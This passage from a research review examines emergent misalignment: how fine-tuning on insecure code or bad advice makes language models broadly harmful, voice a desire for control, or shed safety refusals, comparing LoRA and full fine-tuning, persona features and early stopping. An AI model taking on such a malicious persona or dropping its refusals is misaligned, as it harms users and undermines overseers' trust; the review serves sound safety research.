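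A rank-1 update can still be large. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rank-1 experiment with a scaling factor α of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison was a rank-32 adapter trained on all the usual matrices with an α of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate times α/rank is 0.00512 for the rank-1 adapter, 256 times the 0.00002 for the rank-32 adapter. The rank-1 adapter can therefore move the weights much farther in each direction, although it moves them in far fewer directions.

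Reversing the effect also takes little training. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The health-trained model still wrote more insecure code than the model trained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment without fully removing the original behavior.

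### Is the change sudden?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported that the rank-1 adapter changed direction abruptly during training, at about the time misalignment appeared. To detect such turns, they compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it goes back the way it came. A sudden peak would mean that training first improves the adapter in one direction and then switches to a better direction.

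Rao and colleagues found no reliable transition of this kind. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The measure peaked at around step 200 of the first phase, but the peak didn't match a rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't return when they repeated the risky advice. The experiment covers one model, and the misalignment scores they cite for the comparison come from the rank-32 adapter, so it is weak evidence against the original finding, but it does show that the peak isn't a dependable warning sign.

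Even without a turn in the weights, misaligned answers can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers count them. Suppose alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily during training:

| Average alignment score | Answers scoring below 30 |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

The average falls by 10 points each time, but the misalignment rate barely changes at first and then rises rapidly. Betley and colleagues found that the training loss had already fallen considerably before broad misalignment appeared, which is consistent with a gradual change that their measure detected late.

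Superficial features of the data can also create an apparent jump. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, misalignment dropped sharply after only five training steps (40 examples) on safe advice, and training on risky advice again didn't bring it back. They noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the sharp drop largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

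### Why is narrow misalignment harder to learn?

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and stay harmless otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed that this narrow solution exists, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, but ordinary training on bad medical advice led to the general one. To obtain the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty to the loss:

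total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how much the model's behavior changes on inputs the training data doesn't cover. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't constrain those changes.

They then found that the general solution had a lower loss than the other on the medical training data, even when they rescaled the adapters to the same norm. Its loss also rose less when they added noise to the weights. Edward Turner, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the general solution also gave more bad advice on medical questions held back from training.

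It is surprising that a model can do better on medical data by changing its behavior everywhere. Turner's suggested explanation is that a narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and its mistakes are costly. Suppose the general model gives the harmful token in each training answer a probability of 0.5. Its loss on those tokens is 0.69. The narrow model gives the token a probability of 0.6 when it recognizes the question as medical, but fails to recognize one question in ten and then gives the token a probability of only 0.001. Its loss is

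0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.15

The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.54, but its loss is much worse because the logarithm gives its rare failures so much weight. Turner offers this as a conjecture. He suggests that adding good answers on other subjects to the training data might put the general solution at a disadvantage, but he expects that it would still have the lower loss, for the same reason.

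Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to be enough to reach the narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that broad misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. It also tested 29 learning schedules on one combination of model and subject, and none produced a model with similar or lower training loss and better behavior elsewhere.

These results count against the idea that smaller updates are safer. Suppose the general solution reaches a training loss of 1 with an update norm of 1, and the narrow solution needs a norm of 2 to reach the same loss. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the squared norm gives totals of 1.1 and 1.4, so training with the penalty favors the general solution. In the earlier two-weight model, the shortest update that taught the target was also the one that changed the off-target output. A strict enough limit on the norm would prevent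 broad misalignment, but only by preventing the model from learning much of anything. Penalizing KL divergence on other subjects favors the narrow solution, even if the weights must move farther to reach it.

### Why does the misalignment spread so widely?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Imitating such a speaker lowers the loss on a dataset of bad car-repair advice because it makes that advice more likely, but the same speaker would also give harmful answers about money or politics.

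To look for personas, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, selected the 1,000 out of 2.1 million that seemed most likely to matter, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The feature with the largest effect normally activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them.

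Other experiments by the same team suggest that the model already has a tendency that training can easily strengthen. Training on bad advice had about the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the effect isn't simply safety training wearing off. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer. The written reasoning of some of these models described the model as a "bad boy."

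Drake and Eberstadt found mixed evidence for a persona in open models. Adding their persona direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. But when they steered models away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Training can apparently produce the same behavior in another way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a similar problem. Constraining selected internal features prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training.

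Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose that emergent misalignment can arise from overlap between features, without a persona. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If the directions for bad medical advice and for hostility have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activations by 1 along the first also moves them by 0.3 along the second. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Minegishi and colleagues found that the proximity of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. Overlap in weight space, which the spillover theorem addresses, would have a similar effect.

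A third possibility is that the effect of training depends on what an answer implies about its author. In the *Peer Review File*, one of the *Nature* referees argues that fine-tuning in effect strengthens the motives that would lead someone to write the training answers. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's code probably means harm, while a teacher who writes the same flaw on request doesn't. This fits the educational control well. But another referee suggests a simpler explanation, that the model may associate the insecure code with a harmless phrase in the request and so learn when to write bad code without inferring anything about motives.

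Wang and colleagues also found that training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones, which would make sense if subtle errors suggest deliberate deception. However, the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which were counted as incoherent, so the difference may come from the scoring.

These explanations can all be partly true. A persona could be the model's internal representation of a malicious author, and the overlap between features could determine which training data activates it.

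### Does harm depend on distance from the training data?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They took 822 prompts that leave room for a harmful answer and measured how far each one was from the fine-tuning data, using the original model's activations. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero in the original models.

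The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the variation. They also used the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, but nearby layers gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact layer chosen.

To test the persona explanation, they compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models that had instructions to act evil or examples of evil answers to copy:

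| Source of the harmful behavior | Average harm score (0–100) | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instructions to act evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The averages suggest that fine-tuning does something different from asking a model to play a villain, but the individual results vary a lot. In OLMo, one of the four models, the instructions produced a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did. A persona that is more active near the training data would also produce the pattern in the first row, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a uniform evil persona than against personas in general.

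Li and colleagues also examined whether different datasets strengthen the same direction. Earlier work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues found very similar misalignment directions in models trained on different kinds of harmful advice. In OLMo, Li and colleagues likewise found that the directions from medical and financial advice were highly similar (0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code had almost no similarity (−0.04). In a medical-advice model with 4.5% misalignment, removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. A defense that removes one known direction could therefore make some misaligned models worse.

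### How much do the data and training method matter?

The format of the data can matter as much as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular opinions about art and music as code, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This may be partly because the test questions are conversational.

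In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and fine-tuned a model on each. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another, but much less from one task to another. A model trained to give harmful tutoring in medicine was more likely to give harmful tutoring in finance than harmful critiques in medicine. The eight standard questions don't separate these effects, so they can't show how far misalignment has spread across tasks.

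Askin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small model they pretrained on artificial data. Misalignment also spread more widely when the harmful fine-tuning used a task the model had already learned well. For a hard task, including more misaligned examples in pretraining increased the spread.

A dataset can cause broad misalignment even if only some of its examples are bad. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Bad health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the examples, while insecure code had to make up 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. A model that passes the usual test may therefore already have changed internally.

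The location of an update matters too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured unsafe answers both on the training subject and on others. When they trained all the layers, the two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α is unrelated to LoRA's scaling factor. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions on the other subject. If 84% of its medical answers were unsafe, 31% of its answers on the other subject would be. Changes in learning rate, weight decay and training length mostly moved models along the same line, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned.

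When a run trained only three consecutive layers, the slope could depend on which three it trained. After medical training, the slope for questions about do-it-yourself projects was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The last three layers had the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Since each run trained three layers, the number of layers can't explain the difference. A lower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the training behavior well. The choice of layers also made little difference to how far excessive flattery spread.

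Earlier fine-tuning can also make the effects of later fine-tuning spread further. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied models that adopt different personas under different opening instructions. Training a model on one task without special instructions brought its other personas closer to its default one. After that, new behavior trained under a particular instruction appeared more often when that instruction was absent. The same dataset could therefore affect two versions of a model differently.

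These studies are hard to compare because a single misalignment rate combines many kinds of behavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. Wang and colleagues also found that their models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

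## Does a larger update spread misalignment further?

A larger update does not reliably spread misalignment further. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, low-rank adapters made it broadly misaligned more often than full fine-tuning did, although full fine-tuning changed the model's internal activations more. With bad medical advice, the two methods did about equal harm. In other experiments, stopping early or using a much lower learning rate reduced misalignment while largely preserving the target skill, so larger updates are sometimes worse. Misalignment from insecure code may rise and then fall as an adapter learns the task more thoroughly, but evidence for the fall is limited.

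### The same insecure code, two methods

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, trained all their open models with LoRA. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, they listed full fine-tuning and other LoRA ranks as experiments for others to try. Drake and Eberstadt did both with Qwen2.5-32B. They started from the pretrained model and from its instruction-trained version, and kept the data, prompt format and number of steps the same for every run. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, averaged over four random seeds with 800 answers each:

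| Starting model | Training code | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | Insecure | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Instruction-trained | Secure | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Pretrained only | Insecure | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Pretrained only | Secure | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Three of the four runs behind the 3.4% average gave rates between 2.9% and 5.5%, and the fourth gave 0.1%, no higher than its secure-code control. Differences in training software don't explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA still produced 3.5% misaligned answers when it was run with the same program and learning rate as full fine-tuning.

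Full fine-tuning finished with a higher training loss than LoRA in the same program (0.20 to 0.22, against 0.16 to 0.17), so it might have caused less misalignment because it learned less. But at a lower learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 0.159, and only 6 of its 800 answers (0.75%) were misaligned. This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing the two methods at equal training loss.

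But that model answered most of the questions with code, and only 196 of its answers were coherent prose. If all six of its misaligned answers were prose, about 3% of its prose answers were misaligned. For a rank-32 adapter, 4.75% of all answers and 6.1% of prose answers were misaligned. Counting only prose therefore reduces the gap from a factor of six to a factor of two, and six misaligned answers are too few to measure the gap precisely.

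Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's average activations on a fixed set of answers. Full fine-tuning moved them by about 154 units and a rank-1 adapter by about 88. Their other figures imply a distance of about 79 for the rank-32 adapter. The misalignment rate was 0.1% for full fine-tuning, 10.4% for the rank-1 adapter and about 5% for the rank-32 adapter. The model that moved farthest was therefore the least misaligned, but misalignment did not fall steadily with distance. *An Emergent Mirage* also found that distance was a poor guide to misalignment. The drift in the model's representations went up and down during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

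The direction of movement separates the methods better. The cosine similarity between the movement and the persona direction was +0.11 for the rank-32 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. This comparison is somewhat biased toward LoRA, because the persona direction came from the misaligned answers of LoRA-trained models. On a second set of answers, collected without any misaligned model, the similarity was −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's similarity therefore seems reliably higher, though LoRA may not move the instruction-trained model toward the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, so the security flaws don't explain this movement.

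### Rank, learning rate and replies in code

Misalignment fell as the LoRA rank rose, from 10.4% of answers at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The share of coherent answers rose from 79% at rank 1 to 93% at rank 64.

Models trained at higher ranks also answered the eight non-coding questions with code more often. Drake and Eberstadt report that the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12%. The 12% is probably for full fine-tuning, because the rates they give for rank 64 imply that about 40% of answers at that rank were coherent prose. Answering a request for dinner-party ideas with a Python function is a serious failure, but the misalignment rate counts it as harmless.

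The switch to code also explains some of the apparent improvement. Among coherent prose answers, misalignment fell fivefold, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64, compared with an eightfold drop among all answers.

Rank was not the only thing that changed in this series, because higher-rank adapters also learned the training data better. To separate the two, Drake and Eberstadt repeated the lowest and highest ranks at other learning rates. Here the runs are in order of falling training loss:

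| Rank | Learning rate | Training loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The researchers predicted that rank 1 would cause more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 adapter didn't learn to write code. Every rank-64 run also reached a lower loss than every rank-1 run, so they interpret the pattern as the combined effect of rank and learning rate.

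As the loss declines, the last column rises from zero to 19.6% and then falls to 1.7%. All six runs could therefore fit a single curve, with misalignment highest at an intermediate level of learning and no separate effect of rank. But each run used only one seed, and the four seeds at rank 32 gave rates from 0.1% to 5.5%, so the shape of the curve is uncertain. Training loss also isn't the same as skill at the target task. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the two adapters had considerably different losses, but about 10% of the coherent code from each was insecure.

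Full fine-tuning doesn't fit the curve. With the main settings, it gave 0.1% misaligned answers, while the rank-1 adapter gave 10.4% at about the same training loss.

An earlier study on FAR.AI's website, *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), tested ranks from 2 to 512. The loss on held-out examples improved steadily with rank, but misalignment started low, peaked at around rank 50 and then fell. Drake and Eberstadt found the highest rate at rank 1. Both results are possible if the peak depends on how much the adapter has learned, because changing the learning rate would then move the peak to a different rank. In Drake and Eberstadt's data, rank 64 produced more misalignment than rank 1 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and less at 10⁻⁵. However, the FAR.AI study found misalignment rates of only about 2%, so the position of its peak is hard to determine.

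### Shrinking the full update

If full fine-tuning avoids misalignment because it makes a large change to the weights, forcing it to make a smaller one should bring the misalignment back. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights:

| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
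| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62% | 0% | 99% |
| 10⁻² | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

Misalignment stayed close to zero. The slight rise may come from the scoring, because the scorer has more text to judge when models answer mostly in prose. Full fine-tuning on good medical advice also gave a misalignment rate of 1.0%.

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters more than its norm. The test supports only part of that conclusion. Even the weakest penalty removed most of the insecure-code skill, so no run in the test combined a small update with a well-learned task, which the LoRA runs may have done. The unpenalized model had almost no misalignment, so the test also can't show whether shrinking an update reduces misalignment.

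In these four runs, larger updates disrupted coherence much more than smaller ones, as Fisher's prediction implies, but they did not disrupt alignment more. Some of the incoherence probably came from the habit of replying in code, which the penalty would also have weakened.

Drake and Eberstadt found no misaligned stage during full fine-tuning. They checked eight points in the run, and at most 0.75% of answers were misaligned at any of them. At step 11, only 159 of the 800 answers were code, so code replies weren't hiding much misalignment. The insecure-code skill rose from 3.1% to 13.9% between steps 11 and 67, with no increase in misalignment.

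### Bad advice spreads under both methods

The difference between methods nearly disappeared when the training data was bad medical advice. The instruction-trained model produced misaligned answers 25.1% of the time after rank-32 LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning, compared with at most 1% after training on good medical advice with either method. The data mattered far more than the method. Full fine-tuning on risky financial advice produced an average of 13.9% misaligned answers across the two starting models, and advice on extreme sports produced 6.4%.

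Drake and Eberstadt also cut the full medical update down to its most influential directions, then restored the others in stages. Misalignment increased steadily as they restored more directions, approaching the rate of the full update. This is the clearest case in their work of a larger update causing more misalignment. However, it compares pieces of a single update, and the smaller pieces presumably preserved less of the medical training too.

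The pattern across ranks for insecure code may be specific to one model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Gemma-2-27B wrote insecure code about twice as often as its control (21% against 10%), but only 1.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% for the control. Full fine-tuning also produced less misalignment than LoRA in a code-specialized Qwen model of the same size, with 1 misaligned answer out of 160 (0.6%) against 16 out of 400 (4%).

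### Distance and capacity

Drake and Eberstadt propose that misalignment depends on "distance × capacity". Distance is how far the natural solution to the training task lies from broadly misaligned behavior. Capacity is how easily the training method can build a new solution for that task. They treat both as rough orderings, not as numbers to multiply.

On this account, writing insecure code has little in common with broad misalignment. A low-rank adapter can't easily build a separate mechanism for it, so strengthening the model's existing misaligned persona is an easier way to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism, so it can lower the loss without strengthening the persona. Giving bad medical advice has much more in common with broad misalignment, so learning it leads to broad misalignment with either method.

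To test this, they pushed the model's activations toward the persona and measured the change in training loss. Before training, a push toward the persona reduced the loss on insecure code at a rate of 0.52 per unit, while a random push had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the rate was only 0.004, as expected if the model no longer needed the persona. After full fine-tuning on sports, financial and medical advice, the rates were 0.106, 0.130 and 0.150, and the models' misalignment rates followed the same order.

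This evidence is only suggestive. Four datasets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and the rates come from models that had already been trained. Before training, a push toward the persona also reduced the loss on secure code, at a rate of 0.37, yet secure code didn't cause misalignment. The account correctly predicted that LoRA would spread misalignment from medical advice in the 32-billion-parameter model, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues had already seen this in a smaller model.

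The capacity explanation is also hard to reconcile with the training losses. If full fine-tuning could easily build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, it should have fitted the data at least as well as LoRA, but with the main settings it fitted worse. The distance explanation has a problem too, because the direct measure Drake and Eberstadt tried barely distinguished code from medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o becomes misaligned after training on insecure code, and they suggest that code may lie closer to misalignment in that model. Without an independent measure of distance, this explanation could fit almost any result.

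Li and colleagues found some independent evidence that distance matters. In the original model's activations, the medical, financial and sports datasets occupied similar positions relative to the test prompts, while insecure code and advice rewritten as code were much farther away. But they measured the distance between training data and test prompts, not the distance to a misaligned solution, and their result is not evidence about capacity.

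### Stopping early and lowering the learning rate

The account implies that a low-rank adapter becomes misaligned while learning the task, because it learns the task through the persona. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that misalignment often appeared only after the model had learned most of the task.

Researchers used rank-32 LoRA to train 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They then asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it should do when it disagrees with human orders. A model counted as misaligned if its completions scored significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, counted as misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did with one seed.

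Across the seven misaligned runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill by the latest checkpoint with no significant misalignment. In five of the runs, they had learned at least 90%. For the largest model, this checkpoint came after only 8 of the 40 steps. An update from a fifth of the training could therefore provide nearly all of the target skill without detectable misalignment.

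A checkpoint "without detectable misalignment" may still be slightly misaligned, because a small effect can fail to reach significance. Choosing the latest such checkpoint also makes misalignment seem to start later, since a single non-significant result near the end of training, even one due to chance, determines the choice. In two of the seven runs, the chosen checkpoint was at step 32 or 36, so stopping there would have shortened training very little.

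Hostile system prompts could also reveal hidden differences between models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used them on the 235-billion-parameter model, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped version's completions were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping seems to have mostly suppressed the misalignment in that model rather than prevented it. In the 671-billion-parameter model, the early-stopped version was closer to the secure-code version. Under an "evil" prompt, 45% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for secure code and 74% after full training.

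OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment instead used a learning rate of 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the target skill, and the gap between its alignment score and the secure-code version's shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a 10-point scale. This nearly matched comparison favors gentler training, but it tested only one reduced rate.

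Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on medical advice, all 12 of which became misaligned. On average, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after only 39% of the total drop in training loss. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, which measures skill, but every model became misaligned before reaching 90% of the drop in loss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* likewise reports that misalignment kept increasing as training loss fell in Qwen2.5-32B trained on risky financial advice. The decline in misalignment that Drake and Eberstadt saw at low loss in the same model may therefore be limited to insecure code.

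Training on insecure code did not always reduce truthfulness and alignment together. Thirteen runs became significantly less truthful on a standard test and seven became misaligned, but only five did both, so a checkpoint that looks safe on one measure can already be worse on the other. In 11 of the 13 less truthful runs, stopping early prevented the loss of truthfulness and kept at least 93% of the trained skill. In the other two, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task.

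### Size in a particular direction

Size predicts misalignment better when the direction stays fixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and added them in increasing amounts to the original model, without fine-tuning. Misalignment grew with the amount added, up to 45.4%. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients instead left it at 26.6%, so limiting how far the weights move in those directions did not limit the change in behavior.

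Pushing a model in a harmful direction during training may not have a lasting effect either. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model toward their persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.5% of its later answers were misaligned, the same share as without steering.

The amount of harmful data can also be a misleading measure of update size. In the persona-subspace experiments, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to misalignment, then removed 20% of the harmful ones. Depending on which examples it removed, the misalignment rate fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10.

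## Does harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training in proportion to its size?

Harmless fine-tuning often makes a model answer more harmful requests, but not in proportion to the size of the update. Gentler training and scaling down a finished update both prevent much of the damage. However, two harmless datasets of the same size can have very different effects, and in one closely tracked run, safety held up fairly well at first and then collapsed. Both the size and the direction of an update seem to matter. Researchers disagree about whether the damage comes from movement in a few directions that a defense could block.

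### Fewer refusals after ordinary instructions

An early demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training, on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and answers. Before this, GPT-4 rated 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful. The table shows the share after one pass through the data:

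| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the share at every batch size. Larger batches reduced it, up to a batch size of 64.

The total distance the weights moved doesn't easily explain these figures. One pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 16 and 390 at a batch size of 128. With Adam, a weight could move at most about 0.06 in the run with the lower learning rate and a batch size of 16, and about 0.02 in the run with the higher learning rate and a batch size of 128. But the second run produced more harmful answers (34.2% against 23.6%). If the movement was mostly random, the weights would have moved about equally far in both runs, which wouldn't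 explain the difference either.

Longer training didn't make the models more harmful. The share of highly harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, but was 27.3% after three passes and 23.0% after five. For Llama, the share was 16.1% after one pass, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. These results cover only harm, so they don't show whether the models from the gentler runs were safer because they learned less.

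### How much can careful training prevent?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They trained the same Llama model on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each step, and gave gentler runs extra passes through the data so that they could learn as much. In the results below, the task score is a judge model's 1-to-10 rating of general instruction-following. They counted an answer to a harmful request as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

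| Method | Dolly: task score | Dolly: harmful answers | Alpaca: task score | Alpaca: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.46 | 16.0% | 4.98 | 18.5% |
| Tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.6% | 4.67 | 8.1% |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.7% | 5.38 | 3.1% |
| Replaying safety examples | 4.30 | 4.8% | 4.97 | 9.8% |
| Penalty on distance | 3.81 | 14.4% | 4.13 | 18.5% |

On Dolly, the model with tuned settings had a higher task score than the standard one and gave less than a third as many harmful answers. Extra learning therefore can't explain most of the harm from standard fine-tuning. Tuning the settings also reduced the rate of harmful answers after Dolly training in small models from other companies, from 63.5% to 13.3% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Microsoft's Phi-3.

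Careful settings helped less with disguised harmful requests. On a test of these, the Llama model gave harmful answers 57.5% of the time after standard fine-tuning, 48.9% with careful settings and 37.3% with weight averaging, although some of this weakness may predate the fine-tuning. With careful settings, the model also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled attacks (74.8%, against 80.5% after standard fine-tuning), so part of the improvement may come from refusing more requests in general. With weight averaging, it answered 80.0% of them, almost as many as after standard fine-tuning.

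It isn't clear why weight averaging works so well. After each step, the method updates a running average of the weights:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

Kim and colleagues suggest that the average retains safety knowledge from the original model, and they found the best trade-off at η = 0.25. But by this formula, the original weights make up less than 0.1% of the average after five steps (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001), so the average is close to the newest weights.

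Other tests in the same study support a role for size. Models whose weights had moved farther tended to give more harmful answers. Moving a fine-tuned model halfway back to the original weights brought harmful answers below 3%, with little change in the task score. Halving the update should have left about 8% if harm were proportional to the update's length, or about 4% if it grew with the square of the length, as Fisher's model suggests. Adding random noise of 0.004 per weight also eliminated refusals, while the task score declined only slowly.

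But the size of the update can't explain everything. The penalty on distance lowered the task score but hardly reduced harm. The choice of data mattered far more. Training on 50,000 examples from Orca, a collection of detailed explanations, gave a task score of 5.04 and 0.2% harmful answers. The same amount of Alpaca data gave almost the same task score but 18.5% harmful answers.

### Can training turn toward sensitive directions?

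Unrelated fine-tuning often weakens refusal, which is surprising if refusal depends on only a few directions in weight space, because a random update would barely move the weights along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation called the Alignment Instability Condition. It assumes that safety depends mainly on a few directions with high curvature, and that fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to them. As the weights move, however, the slopes of the fine-tuning loss change, and training begins to move the weights in the sensitive directions.

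Let t be the training time, g the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, the weights move by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second may have one. If it does, movement in those directions grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would grow with t², and doubling the time would only quadruple it.

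For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy, where x is a weight with no effect on refusal and y is one that refusal depends on. Both start at zero. The loss initially slopes only along x, so training moves only x. Once x reaches 0.5, the slope along y is −0.1, and training raises y as well. If the safety loss has a curvature of 100 along y, the damage builds up like this:

| Training time | x | y | Rise in safety loss |
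|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
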